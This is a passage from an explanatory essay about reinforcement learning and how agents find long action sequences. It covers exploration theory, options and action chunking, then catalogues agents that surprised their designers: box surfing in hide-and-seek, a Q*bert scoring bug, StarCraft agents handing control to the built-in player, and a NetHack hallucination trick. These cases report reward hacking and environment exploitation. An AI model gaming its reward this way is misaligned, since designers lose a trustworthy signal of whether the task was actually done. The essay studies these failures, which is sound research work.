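In some environments the outcomes do multiply almost as fast as the sequences. Rubik's cube has six faces, and a player can turn each by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which makes 18 actions. *Towards Learning Rubik's Cube with N-tuple-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives the number of positions these turns can produce, about 43 quintillion:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8! \times 12! \times 3^7 \times 2^{11} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{19}$$

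The eight corner pieces can occupy the corner places in $8!$ orders. Seven of them can each sit in any of three orientations, which together determine the orientation of the eighth. The twelve edge pieces can occupy their places in $12!$ orders, and eleven of them can each sit in either of two orientations. The factor of ½ is needed because no series of turns can swap two pieces and leave everything else in place.

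Because of these restrictions, turns can reach only one twelfth of the configurations that someone could make by taking the cube apart and reassembling it. No series of turns can solve the cube from the others. As in the storeroom, only some conceivable configurations are reachable.

Cube turns also produce duplicates, but not many. There are 18 × 18 = 324 sequences of two turns. Turning the same face twice has the same result as turning it once or not at all, so excluding those sequences leaves 18 × 15 = 270. Turns of opposite faces have the same result in either order, which removes another 27. The remaining 243 matches the number of positions two turns from solved in the table that Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba and colleagues published in *God's Number is 20*.

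Removing all such duplicates lowers the long-run branching factor, the factor by which the count grows with each turn, from 18 to about 13.35, according to *Predicting the Performance of IDA\* using Conditional Distributions* (2014). The table shows growth close to that rate up to about 15 turns. *Universality in Collective Intelligence on the Rubik's Cube* (2025) finds a higher branching factor for a cube with four layers.

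Ten turns of the cube allow 3.6 trillion sequences, about three times as many as 20 moves on the open grid, but they reach some 251 billion positions, compared with 441 on the grid. The order of the turns nearly always matters on the cube, while the result on the grid depends only on how often the agent moves in each direction.

The number of Rubik's Cube positions that can be reached stops growing once every position has been reached. Most positions need 17 or 18 turns to solve, and in July 2010 Rokicki and three colleagues proved that none needs more than 20. Google donated the computer time for the proof, equivalent to about 35 years on one good desktop machine.

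A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions but only about 7 quintillion sequences of 15 or fewer turns, so some positions must need at least 16. By 1980, mathematicians had raised this minimum to 18 by leaving out duplicate sequences. Counting sequences can prove that an agent has too few steps to reach every state, but not that it can reach any particular state.

A large number of outcomes need not be alarming. All 43 quintillion positions of a Rubik's Cube are rearrangements of its colours, and anyone who knows the rules can describe them all in a sentence. The storeroom has only 21 configurations, but they include the one its designer was trying to prevent.

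### Building any computation from a few inputs

A computer is an environment whose states include programs, and its outcomes are much harder to describe in advance. A computer needs very few kinds of action. Subleq, short for "subtract and branch on result less than or equal to zero", is a computer design with a single instruction. Each instruction names three memory addresses, A, B and C, as Mazonka and Kolodin (2011) describe in *A Simple Multi-Processor Computer Based on Subleq*. The machine subtracts the number stored at A from the number stored at B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, the machine continues from address C. Otherwise it goes on to the next instruction.

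A program can add two numbers using only subtraction. Suppose address A holds 3, address B holds 4, a spare address Z holds 0, and each instruction's third address points to the next instruction.

| Instruction | A | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Subtract A from Z | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Subtract Z from B | 3 | 7 | −3 |
| Subtract Z from Z | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Mazonka and Kolodin used steps like these to build multiplication, function calls and a compiler that translates a simplified version of the programming language C into Subleq. They also put 28 Subleq processors on one inexpensive chip.

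With unlimited memory, Subleq is Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any computer can. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) proves this for a slightly restricted version by translating the two instructions of the Minsky machine, a simple theoretical computer already known to be Turing complete, into Subleq. The first instruction adds 1 to a number and translates into a single Subleq instruction. The second subtracts 1, or jumps elsewhere in the program if the number is already 0, and translates into five.

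Describing Subleq as having "one instruction" slightly understates its variety, because the instruction takes three addresses. In action-space terms, Subleq has one kind of action with three parameters. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) runs Subleq on a network of very simple artificial neurons, with a memory of 256 one-byte numbers. Even with so little memory, the three addresses can be combined in $256^3$ ways, about 16.8 million.

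Rubik's cube shows that a system can have many combinations of moves and still be unable to run programs of any kind. Subleq can run them because it also has a memory that keeps results and a jump that depends on them. The jump lets the machine repeat steps and test conditions, instead of running through its instructions once and stopping. No general method can decide whether such a program will ever reach a given state, which limits what designers can rule out in advance. Agents that write and run code have the power to run such programs in their action space from the start.

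An environment can also allow this by accident. In *Super Mario World*, a platform game for the Super Nintendo console, a player's actions are button presses that make Mario run, jump or pick things up. Masterjun's *Submission #4156*, published in January 2014, gave a sequence of button presses that made the console execute new code. Masterjun worked out this tool-assisted run in advance on a simulated console, and a device later played the button presses into a real one.

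For about 100 seconds the run consists of odd but ordinary play. Masterjun moves objects to chosen places, since the console records their positions in memory, and then uses glitches to create an object that the finished game never uses. The console searches for this object's code in the wrong place and lands on the memory filled with the objects' positions. From there it jumps to the memory that stores the state of the controllers and begins treating button presses as processor instructions.

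With eight controllers connected, each sending 16 bits per reading, and three readings per frame, the device could send 48 bytes of code per frame at about 60 frames a second. By the $K^d$ formula, that gives $2^{384}$ possible inputs per frame, a number with 116 digits. The number of possible inputs was the same during the first 100 seconds, when they could only be used to play *Super Mario World*.

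Two years later, a player called Seth Bling did something similar by hand on an unmodified console. It took him under an hour, according to Popular Science's *Super Mario and Flappy Bird Hacked Together Into One Game*. A glitch wrote Mario's horizontal position into memory, so Bling could enter a byte by standing on the right pixel. Hackaday's *Hacking Flappy Bird by Playing Mario* (2016) says the first few bytes formed a routine that showed Mario's position on the coin counter, which made it easier to position him for the rest. Bling then entered a small loading program that accepted a byte with each spin-jump, and used it to write a simple version of the mobile game *Flappy Bird*. He told Hackett (2016), in *This 'Super Mario World' Hacker Wins*, that the game took 331 bytes.

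Both runs prove that such sequences are possible. They are weak evidence about what a learning agent would find, since the players knew the game's code in detail and planned every step. But they show that you can't tell much about what a player can make happen in a game from the list of buttons alone. A check in the game's program that rejected unused objects would have blocked Masterjun's route, even with the same buttons available.

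## How an agent finds one useful sequence among many

Only one of the storeroom robot's 65,536 eight-step sequences ends in the storeroom. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for entering and nothing otherwise, and starts again after every eight steps. If it picks actions uniformly at random, it needs 65,536 attempts on average to earn its first reward. Until then, the rewards give it no basis for preferring one action to another.

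Every extra step in the required sequence makes the wait four times as long. Trained agents complete tasks that take far more than eight steps, so they must find sequences another way.

### Combination locks

Theorists use an environment called a combination lock to prove how badly random exploration can fail. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the classic version, in which the agent has to make $H$ correct choices in a row. At each step, one of two actions leads to the next state and the other ends the attempt, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A random agent opens the lock with probability $1/2^H$, about one in a million for 20 steps and one in a quadrillion for 50.

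In ε-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. With no reward before the end of the chain, its ratings contain no information, so it still has to guess the whole combination at once.

An agent that works through the sequences systematically may still have to try half of them for an even chance of finding the best one. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) shows that $T\lceil|\mathcal{A}|^T/2\rceil$ steps are enough for this in any deterministic environment, which is 262,144 steps in the storeroom. The paper also proves that for every learning algorithm there is some environment in which it does almost no better.

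The storeroom isn't such an environment, because its sequences lead to few configurations. An agent can record which actions it has tried in each configuration and seek out the ones it hasn't. For R-MAX, an algorithm of this kind, Laidlaw and colleagues give a limit of states × actions × horizon, which is 21 × 4 × 8 = 672 steps in the storeroom. The classic combination lock is just as easy for such an agent, since it has only $H+2$ states.

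This method requires the agent to recognise a state when it returns to it. The locks in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prevent this by giving each correct position $2^H$ different appearances, so the agent almost never sees the same one twice. Starting the agent near the end of a lock, so that it can learn the combination backwards, may not help enough either. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) builds a lock where it doesn't, even though the agent only has to choose among $2^H$ fixed sequences built from two actions.

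### Passing reward backwards

An agent that has reached the storeroom once must still work out which of its actions mattered. Researchers call this credit assignment. The usual solution is to estimate a value for each state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there if it acts well. The estimate for state $s$ comes from the estimates for the states one step away:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\, r + \gamma V(s') \,\right]$$

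Here $r$ is the reward for action $a$, and $s'$ is the next state. Suppose the robot knows the result of every action, all values start at zero and the discount factor is 0.9. In each sweep it updates the value of every configuration once, using the values from the sweep before. This table shows when each configuration on the successful route first gets a value above zero.

| Sweep | Robot | Crate | Best action | Value |
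|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 4 | on the plate | right, into the storeroom | 1 |
| 2 | cell 3 | on the plate | right | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| 3 | cell 2 | on the plate | right | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| 4 | cell 2 | with the robot | put down | 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73 |
| 5 | cell 1 | with the robot | right | 0.66 |
| 6 | cell 1 | cell 1 | pick up | 0.59 |
| 7 | cell 2 | cell 1 | left | 0.53 |
| 8 | cell 3 | cell 1 | left | 0.48 |

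The starting state has a value of $0.9^7$, about 0.48, because seven actions come before the one that earns the reward. The robot can now reach the reward by choosing the action with the highest value at each step.

The designer missed the importance of "put down", which brings no immediate reward and doesn't change the door. The robot still prefers this action, because putting the crate down on the plate has a value of 0.73, while wasting a step there has a value of only 0.66. The robot can make this choice without any concept of a door or of propping one open.

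Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) prove in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* that, in deterministic environments with a single goal, the number of sweeps a state needs equals the length of its shortest solution. The storeroom therefore needs eight sweeps. Each sweep compares four actions in the 20 configurations outside the storeroom, so the calculation takes 640 comparisons, about a hundredth of the number of sequences.

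An agent that doesn't know the results in advance can't sweep through places it has never been. In Q-learning, a standard method, it updates its rating of an action only after taking it, so the first success teaches the robot only the last step. Suppose it follows its ratings where it has any and acts at random elsewhere. To extend the trail by one step, it needs seven lucky actions, then six, and so on. On average this takes at most

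$$4^8 + 4^7 + \dots + 4 = 87{,}380$$

attempts, and three quarters of them come before the first reward. If the robot instead stores its successful attempt and replays it from the last step to the first, one pass can carry the reward all the way to the start. In this world, credit assignment is cheap compared with exploration.

### Options, good and bad

Exploration gets easier if the agent has fewer decisions to make. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define an option by the states in which the agent can start it, the policy the agent follows while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each state. For example, the agent can start the option "open-the-door" only where there is a door. It then reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends once the door is open. A primitive action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the agent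 can choose from a single list of primitive actions and longer options.

Suppose the storeroom robot has a fifth choice, "put the crate on the plate". From the start it runs for five steps: left, left, pick up, right, put down. The robot then has to choose "right" three times. That makes four decisions among five choices, or $5^4 = 625$ combinations, one of which works. (Random choices actually succeed in about one eight-step attempt in 500, because the robot can also do the first part of the job itself and then call the option.)

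Options also spread reward information back to earlier states faster. When an option lasts $k$ steps, the update adds the discounted rewards collected along the way to $\gamma^k$ times the value of the state where the option stopped. Here the start state gets the value $0.9^5 \times 0.81 \approx 0.48$, the same as before, but in four sweeps.

The option makes the robot about 130 times more likely to find an existing route by chance. The route still takes eight steps, and the option doesn't let the robot reach any new states. A designer might well add it for an innocent reason, such as keeping the crate tidy.

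A poor option makes a useful sequence harder to find. If the fifth choice carried the crate to cell 4 instead, it would never help within eight steps, and a random robot would succeed once in 390,625 attempts, about a sixth as often as with no option at all.

Even options that work perfectly can slow learning, as Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) found in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to walk from one room of a four-room grid to a goal in the opposite room. Some versions of the agent also had four options, each of which took it to a doorway by the best path. The agent that could use these options everywhere from the beginning learned more slowly than the agent without them. The goal was at least five steps from any doorway, and about half of the agent's random choices were options that sent it back to one. By a rough calculation, it would choose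 five single steps in a row only about one time in 30, and those steps also had to go in the right direction.

Agents that received the options only after 20 attempts, or that couldn't use them in the goal room, learned faster than agents with only primitive actions. But when Jong and colleagues tested options that the agent had to learn from stored experience, replaying that experience without creating options improved learning just as much. Some of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to options may therefore have come from replay.

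Whether options can help also depends on how much the solutions to a task have in common. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama measure this with a quantity they call incompressibility, which is high when solutions share few reusable pieces. They compared it with the benefit of options that an existing algorithm had learned:

| Environment | Incompressibility | Training steps needed with options, relative to without |
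|---|---|---|
| Cliff-walking grid | 0.00 | 0.0007% |
| Grid with two objects to visit | 0.15 | 0.02% |
| 8-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 0.52 | 64% |
| 2 × 2 Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 73% |

The results fit the theory, although they come from only four environments with five runs each. Where options didn't help, the researchers recorded 100%, so the table can't show any harm from options. According to their theory, in some environments adding any fixed action sequence to the list of actions makes learning harder.

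The theory also suggests that options help exploration more than they help credit assignment. The researchers estimate the difficulty of learning from existing experience as the number of choices times the length of the shortest solution. In the storeroom, the crate option reduces this from 4 × 8 = 32 to 5 × 4 = 20, a much smaller gain than in exploration. *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) likewise proves an advantage for options only in certain simple scenarios.

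### Starting with an easier problem

Designers can also arrange the training so that the agent never faces the full search. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on searching for the shapes a molecule can take, analyses a series of combination locks, each one step longer than the last. An agent that has opened the nine-step lock has only one new step to guess in the ten-step lock. With $A$ actions, the total number of samples needed for locks of up to $T$ steps grows roughly as $AT^3$, compared with $2^T$ for an agent that starts on the longest one. With two actions and 20 steps, ignoring constants, that is 16,000 samples instead of about a million. Competing agents can set each other such a series of problems, as happened in a simulated game of hide-and-seek.

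In *Growing Action Spaces*, Synnaeve, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) enlarge the set of actions during training without changing the environment. The agent starts with a restricted set and learns values for several sets at the same time, so what it learns with few actions carries over to the full task. They tested the method on simple control tasks and on large *StarCraft* battles, where the agent commands many units at once. Because the agent has every action by the end of training, the small initial set doesn't permanently limit what it can do.

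Prior knowledge can have a larger effect than any of these. Suppose a robot learns to imitate recordings and then picks the right action with probability 0.9 at each step. It completes all eight steps with probability $0.9^8$, or about 43%, which is 28,000 times the probability with random choices. Reinforcement learning then has plenty of successful attempts to learn from.

But the chance of success still shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. At 90% accuracy per step, the robot would complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, while at 99% it would succeed 37% of the time. The benefit also depends on what the recordings contain. A robot trained on recordings of other robots pacing between cells 3 and 4 might almost never pick up the crate, and so take longer to find the storeroom than a robot that acts at random.

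### Chunks of actions

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to shorten the horizon without hand-made options. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, Li, Zhou and Levine (2025) train a policy that picks the next five actions as a chunk and carries them all out before observing the environment again.

Chunking alone doesn't reduce the search. If the storeroom robot's eight steps become two chunks of four, it chooses twice among $4^4 = 256$ chunks, which still gives $256^2 = 65{,}536$ possible sequences. The method works because a second network learns from recorded behaviour which chunks are plausible, and the agent samples some of those and picks the highest-rated one. This resembles having a large supply of ready-made options taken from the recordings.

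Longer updates can also misrate actions when an agent doesn't use chunks. Suppose the storeroom robot once put the crate on the plate and then wandered for four steps. If it rates "put down" by the result of all five steps, it gives a good action a low rating because of the wandering. A chunked agent gives that low rating to the whole chunk, "put down and wander", and can rate "put down and walk right" separately.

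The researchers tested this on 25 simulated tasks for robot arms. Each agent trained for a million steps on recordings and then practised for another million.

| Version of the agent | Success on all 25 tasks | Success on the five four-cube tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 63% | 12% |
| One action at a time, with rewards added up over several steps | 50% | 0% |
| Chunks of five actions | 86% | 73% |

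The chunked agent's hand also paused less and covered a wider area early in training. When the researchers added chunks to another algorithm not tied to the recorded behaviour, its overall success fell from 67% to 61%. *SEAR* (2026) also reports unsatisfying results from simply adding chunks to an existing method, and changes the training algorithm to make the chunks work.

On tasks with three cubes, chunks of ten actions gave the best final results, while an agent with chunks of 50 never succeeded. A robot that commits to 50 actions can't correct a slip until they are over, and it must predict far more at once. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) lets the agent rate chunks of one length and carry out chunks of another. Each length is still fixed across states, even though the best length may vary from one state to the next.

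### Long horizons with plenty of data

Long tasks can be hard even when an agent doesn't have to explore. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) removed the need for exploration by training agents only on recordings, with up to a billion steps for each task, a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks included arranging eight cubes and steering a simulated humanoid through a giant maze. All four standard methods failed completely with the eight cubes. Using much larger networks didn't solve the problem.

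Park and colleagues blame errors that build up as value is passed backward, because a neural network's estimates are slightly wrong and each one depends on the next. They tested this on combination locks with 256 to 4,096 states, using data that covered every part of the lock. One agent passed value back one step at a time and another 64 steps at a time, which cuts a chain of 4,096 updates to 64. As the locks grew, the one-step agent's performance fell faster and its value estimates were much less accurate.

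On the large tasks, the researchers' method, SHARSA, combined longer updates with two policies, one that picks an intermediate state to aim for and one that picks the actions to get there. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with worthwhile results on all four tasks, but neither mastered all four.

Shortening the horizon can also throw away what the agent needs to know. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if an agent learns only from recorded segments of a fixed length, good and bad policies can become indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. If the storeroom robot learned from separate three-step clips, for example, no clip that included putting down the crate would include the reward. (Some researchers make training short-sighted on purpose, to keep agents from learning long plans.)

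### Abstract actions inside a sequence model

Language models produce text one token, or small unit of text, at a time, and during reinforcement learning they usually explore by varying single tokens. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, studied the same kind of exploration in smaller models that predict movements instead of words. The models learned from recordings of agents visiting coloured locations, either by moving through a grid or by walking as a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings weren't labelled with the location an agent was heading for.

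The test tasks required longer routes that visited the locations in new orders, and gave a reward only for a complete route. When the researchers sampled one action at a time, the trained model succeeded about once in a million attempts. It reproduced stretches of behaviour from its training data but didn't combine them in new ways. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method often used on language models, failed because it had almost no successes to learn from.

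The researchers then trained a second network to steer the first by changing its internal activity. This controller holds one setting for many steps and learns when to switch to another. Although it was given no labels, its settings came to correspond to aims such as "go to blue", and it switched almost exactly when the recorded agents changed their destination. Reinforcement learning over these settings reached a high success rate, while none of the alternatives did so within a million attempts. One alternative, which had to choose a new setting at every step, also succeeded fairly often at first but didn't improve. This suggests that the long-lasting settings mattered for credit assignment as well as exploration.

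The designers built these tasks from reusable pieces, and the models were small and trained for the purpose. Kobayashi and colleagues leave open whether the method works for large language models. Still, the agent in these experiments found long sequences absent from its training data by recombining familiar parts, which takes much less luck than finding each action separately.

### Predicting when learning succeeds

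Laidlaw and colleagues tried to explain why deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, succeeds in some environments and fails in others. They collected 155 deterministic environments, mostly short portions of video games, and listed every state in each one, sometimes tens of millions.

In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by choosing, at each step, the action that would have the best average result if all later actions were random. PPO, the learning algorithm from the earlier action-space tests, found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

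The effective horizon extends this idea. Imagine an agent that tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ random runs to the end, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. Repeating this for all $T$ steps takes $T^2|\mathcal{A}|^k m$ steps of experience, or $T^2|\mathcal{A}|^H$ with

$$H = k + \log_{|\mathcal{A}|} m.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ that gives the agent at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

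In the storeroom, the only useful first action is "left", and random actions after it succeed once in 16,384 runs. The agent therefore needs roughly $m = 4^7$ runs to notice that "left" is better, so with $k = 1$ the effective horizon is about 1 + 7 = 8, no shorter than the real horizon. If every correct step earned a reward, a few runs would be enough. The first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway* have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. PPO solved them in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives about $10^{25}$.

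Across the environments, training times predicted from the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.81 with PPO's actual times, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. Individual predictions were still typically off by a factor of about 31. The effective horizon was less successful at predicting how much faster agents would learn when given extra rewards for partial progress, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. An older measure did better for DQN.

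The effective horizon also leaves out generalisation, an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of states and transitions, and anyone who has that table can use it to check whether a harmful state is reachable. For environments too large for such a table, researchers still have to train an agent to see what it finds.

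## Sequences that surprised the designers of games and simulations

The best-documented case of training turning up an unforeseen sequence comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, describe how they trained a team of hiders against a team of seekers in a physics simulator. Most of them worked at the AI company OpenAI. Each game had one to three agents on each side, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and fixed walls in random places. An agent had three kinds of action and could use all of them in the same step:

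- **Move:** push itself in any horizontal direction, and turn.
- **Grab:** hold on to the closest object for as long as the action stays on.
- **Lock:** fix a nearby object in place, so that only the agent's own team can unlock it.

A game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earned any reward during that time. After that, each hider received 1 at every step if all the hiders were out of sight, and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. The reward did not depend on boxes or ramps.

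Both teams learned with PPO by playing against each other, so whenever one team improved, the other faced a harder problem. Six strategies appeared in turn:

| Strategy | Games played so far | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders ran away and seekers ran after them |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them |
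| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers moved a ramp to the fort and jumped in |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the fort |
| Surf defence | Later still | Hiders locked all the boxes before building their fort |

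Baker and colleagues had thought ramp defence would be the last strategy, because it seemed to leave the seekers without a tool. About 270 million games later, the seekers began to surf. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted the hiding, the chasing and the forts, but not the surfing. In its post about the experiment, OpenAI says it "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies.

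Box surfing depends on two rules of the simulated world. The first is that an agent's move action pushes it along whether or not it is touching the ground. On the floor this looks like walking, and in mid-air it only lets the agent steer. The second is that a grabbed object moves with the agent, so an agent can drag a box across the floor. Neither rule alone gets a seeker over a wall, but together they let a seeker standing on a box grab it and push itself forward, taking the box along. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because their feet push the crate backwards as hard as they push themselves forwards.

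Box surfing was possible from the first game, but the agents needed about 91 billion steps of play to find it. When the researchers used much smaller batches of data for each update, training never reached ramp defence, and when they varied the starting layout less, fewer of the six strategies appeared. With less computing power, the same actions and rules could have produced no surprising results.

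The agents found other tricks during development. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, reports that the play area originally had no edge. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away backwards forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving. The hiders then discovered that a ramp pushed into a corner at just the right angle went through the boundary wall, and the seekers could no longer use it.

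### Three kinds of surprise

The hiders who got rid of solid ramps by passing them through a wall exploited a fault in the environment, because its makers had not meant to allow this.

Box surfing is better described as an unnoticed consequence of known rules. The simulator pushed the agents and attached the boxes as designed, but nobody had worked out what the two rules allowed together. This classification is debatable. Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator, and Baker and colleagues list it among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that their agents exploited.

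A legitimate discovery also follows from known rules, but the designers welcome it as a solution to the task they set. Their attitude distinguishes it from an unnoticed consequence, and two people can judge the same sequence differently.

The reward may also be at fault. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. Dharna and colleagues divide it into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment is flawed. They admit the boundary is fuzzy, partly because it can depend on how researchers fix the problem. It is therefore clearer to classify the surprise first and consider the reward separately.

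### Faults in the environment

In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it and seven other games, using joystick movements as actions and the game score as the reward. They used an evolution strategy, which makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, lets each copy play, and blends the 50 best into the next network. They wanted to compare its scores with those of a more specialised method.

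One network completed the first level of *Q\*bert* and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score shot up to nearly a million points, but the game did not move on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the game responded this way.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the previous record was around 24,000 points, and that even the game's original developers had not known of the bug. The developers had worked on a different version, however. The sequence is also easily disrupted. The same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games, although the games differed only in their opening moments. Of the three networks trained on *Q\*bert* for the full time, only one averaged more than 17,000 points.

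The same study describes a second trick, in which the agent waits until an enemy is next to it and jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the agent loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain a new one, so it can keep repeating the trick. If so, the trick is an unnoticed consequence of the scoring rules. Lehman and colleagues say instead that the game fails to count the lost life, which would make the trick a bug that other people already knew about.

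In the *StarCraft II* case, the agents won by letting the game's built-in computer player fight for them. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues had built a set of small battles in which each agent controls one soldier, moving it and choosing what to attack. The reward rose during training, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to walk out of the area in which the training software controlled the soldiers. Outside that area, the computer player took over, and it fought quite well. The researchers fixed this by changing what happens at the boundary.

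A single action can be enough to surprise designers. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an unlimited board. One program used an evolved neural network that could choose extremely distant squares. According to Lehman and colleagues, the network evolved to play such a square straight away, a legal move that won many games. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

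An environment can also be faulty because it was learned. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what happens in *Doom*, then trained an agent entirely inside those predictions, hoping it would learn to play the real game. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing and extinguished fireballs that had begun to form. Moving this way does not have the same effect in the real game, so a policy that relies on it fails there. The agent also had access to the predicting network's internal state, which made such weaknesses easier to find.

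The *Super Mario World* runs exploited faults too, but players who knew the code planned them, whereas no one planned the sequences above.

### Known rules with unnoticed consequences

Disabling an action does not always remove its effects. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ecarlat and colleagues with a robot arm and a small box. An evolutionary algorithm, MAP-Elites, searched for as many different ways to move the box around a table as possible. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that the arm could no longer open or close it. They expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, the algorithm found movements that hit the box with the gripper in a way that forced the fingers open, and the fingers then held the box firmly.

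Here the designers had deliberately removed an action, and the arm regained most of its abilities by using its remaining joints. The researchers had assumed that only the gripper's motor could open the gripper, much as the storeroom designer assumed that only the robot would hold down the plate. The physics worked correctly.

Something similar happened by accident in 1996, when a change to a simulator disabled the main motor of another robot arm. The arm was supposed to reach points in mid-air, and without that motor it had no direct way to turn towards distant ones. Evolution took five times as long as usual but still succeeded. The arm moved its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, which turned the whole robot a little, and it repeated this until it reached the point. The researchers discovered that the motor was disabled only when they watched the robot move.

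*NetHack*, a well-known dungeon game from 1987, is played by typing commands. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. They expected this to require fighting, finding a route and staying alive. Earlier methods had often failed at the task, but theirs succeeded 40% of the time.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent stayed on the first level, where it hunted, killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating it made the character hallucinate, so the monsters on the screen kept changing appearance at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which satisfied the task's success check.

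Hallucination is a normal part of *NetHack*, and the check failed only during hallucination. Earlier algorithms tried in this environment had not found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their agent found it because it explored better. The agent received an extra reward based on a language model's judgement of what progress in *NetHack* looks like.

The *StarCraft II* battles also surprised their designers. Some enemy soldiers have shields that recharge. At one stage the researchers rewarded agents for the damage they did, and the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, let their shields recharge and then shoot the shields down again. Players know that the shields recharge, but the designers had not considered how this would affect a reward for damage.

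Outside games, a controller that lacks information about wear and tear can strain the machine it operates. A tokamak is a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas, or plasma, in place. A team led by Jonas Degrave trained a neural network to control the coils of a tokamak in Switzerland. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which some of the physicists had thought impossible, partly by using coils intended for a different purpose. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, later said in an interview that a human engineer would never have used those coils that way because of the mechanical strain. The physicists asked the team not to do it again, in case the machine broke.

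The team removed the coils from the action space and trained a new controller, which succeeded because the reactor didn't need those coils for the task. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, removing "grab" would also have prevented the agents from building forts.

### Legitimate discoveries

MAP-Elites also produced a welcome surprise for Antoine Cully and colleagues, who wanted a six-legged robot to have many different walks so that it could switch to another one after damage. In simulation, the algorithm searched for the fastest walk for each combination of the percentages of time that the six feet touched the ground. The researchers assumed that it would find no walk with 0% for all six feet, but it found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

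In 2024, Sumeet Batra and colleagues had a similar experience with a simulated humanoid. Such simulations normally stop an attempt when the robot's body drops too low, because it has probably fallen. When the researchers removed this rule, the robot immediately fell over and learned to slide forward on its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. The robot's controls had not changed, but the rule had ended every attempt before the slide could begin.

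The most famous discovery is a single move in the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, so the action space is the set of points where the rules allow a stone. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one, and Go players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line.

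David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalled in an interview that spectators thought someone had misplaced the stone. The move turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, remembers that the colleague explaining the game there was surprised and paused before trying to make sense of the move.

Unlike box surfing, move 37 was known to be possible, and everyone in the room knew what the board would look like afterwards. They misjudged how good the move was because its value depended on the many moves that would follow. A complete list of legal moves would have included move 37 but would not have distinguished it from the others.

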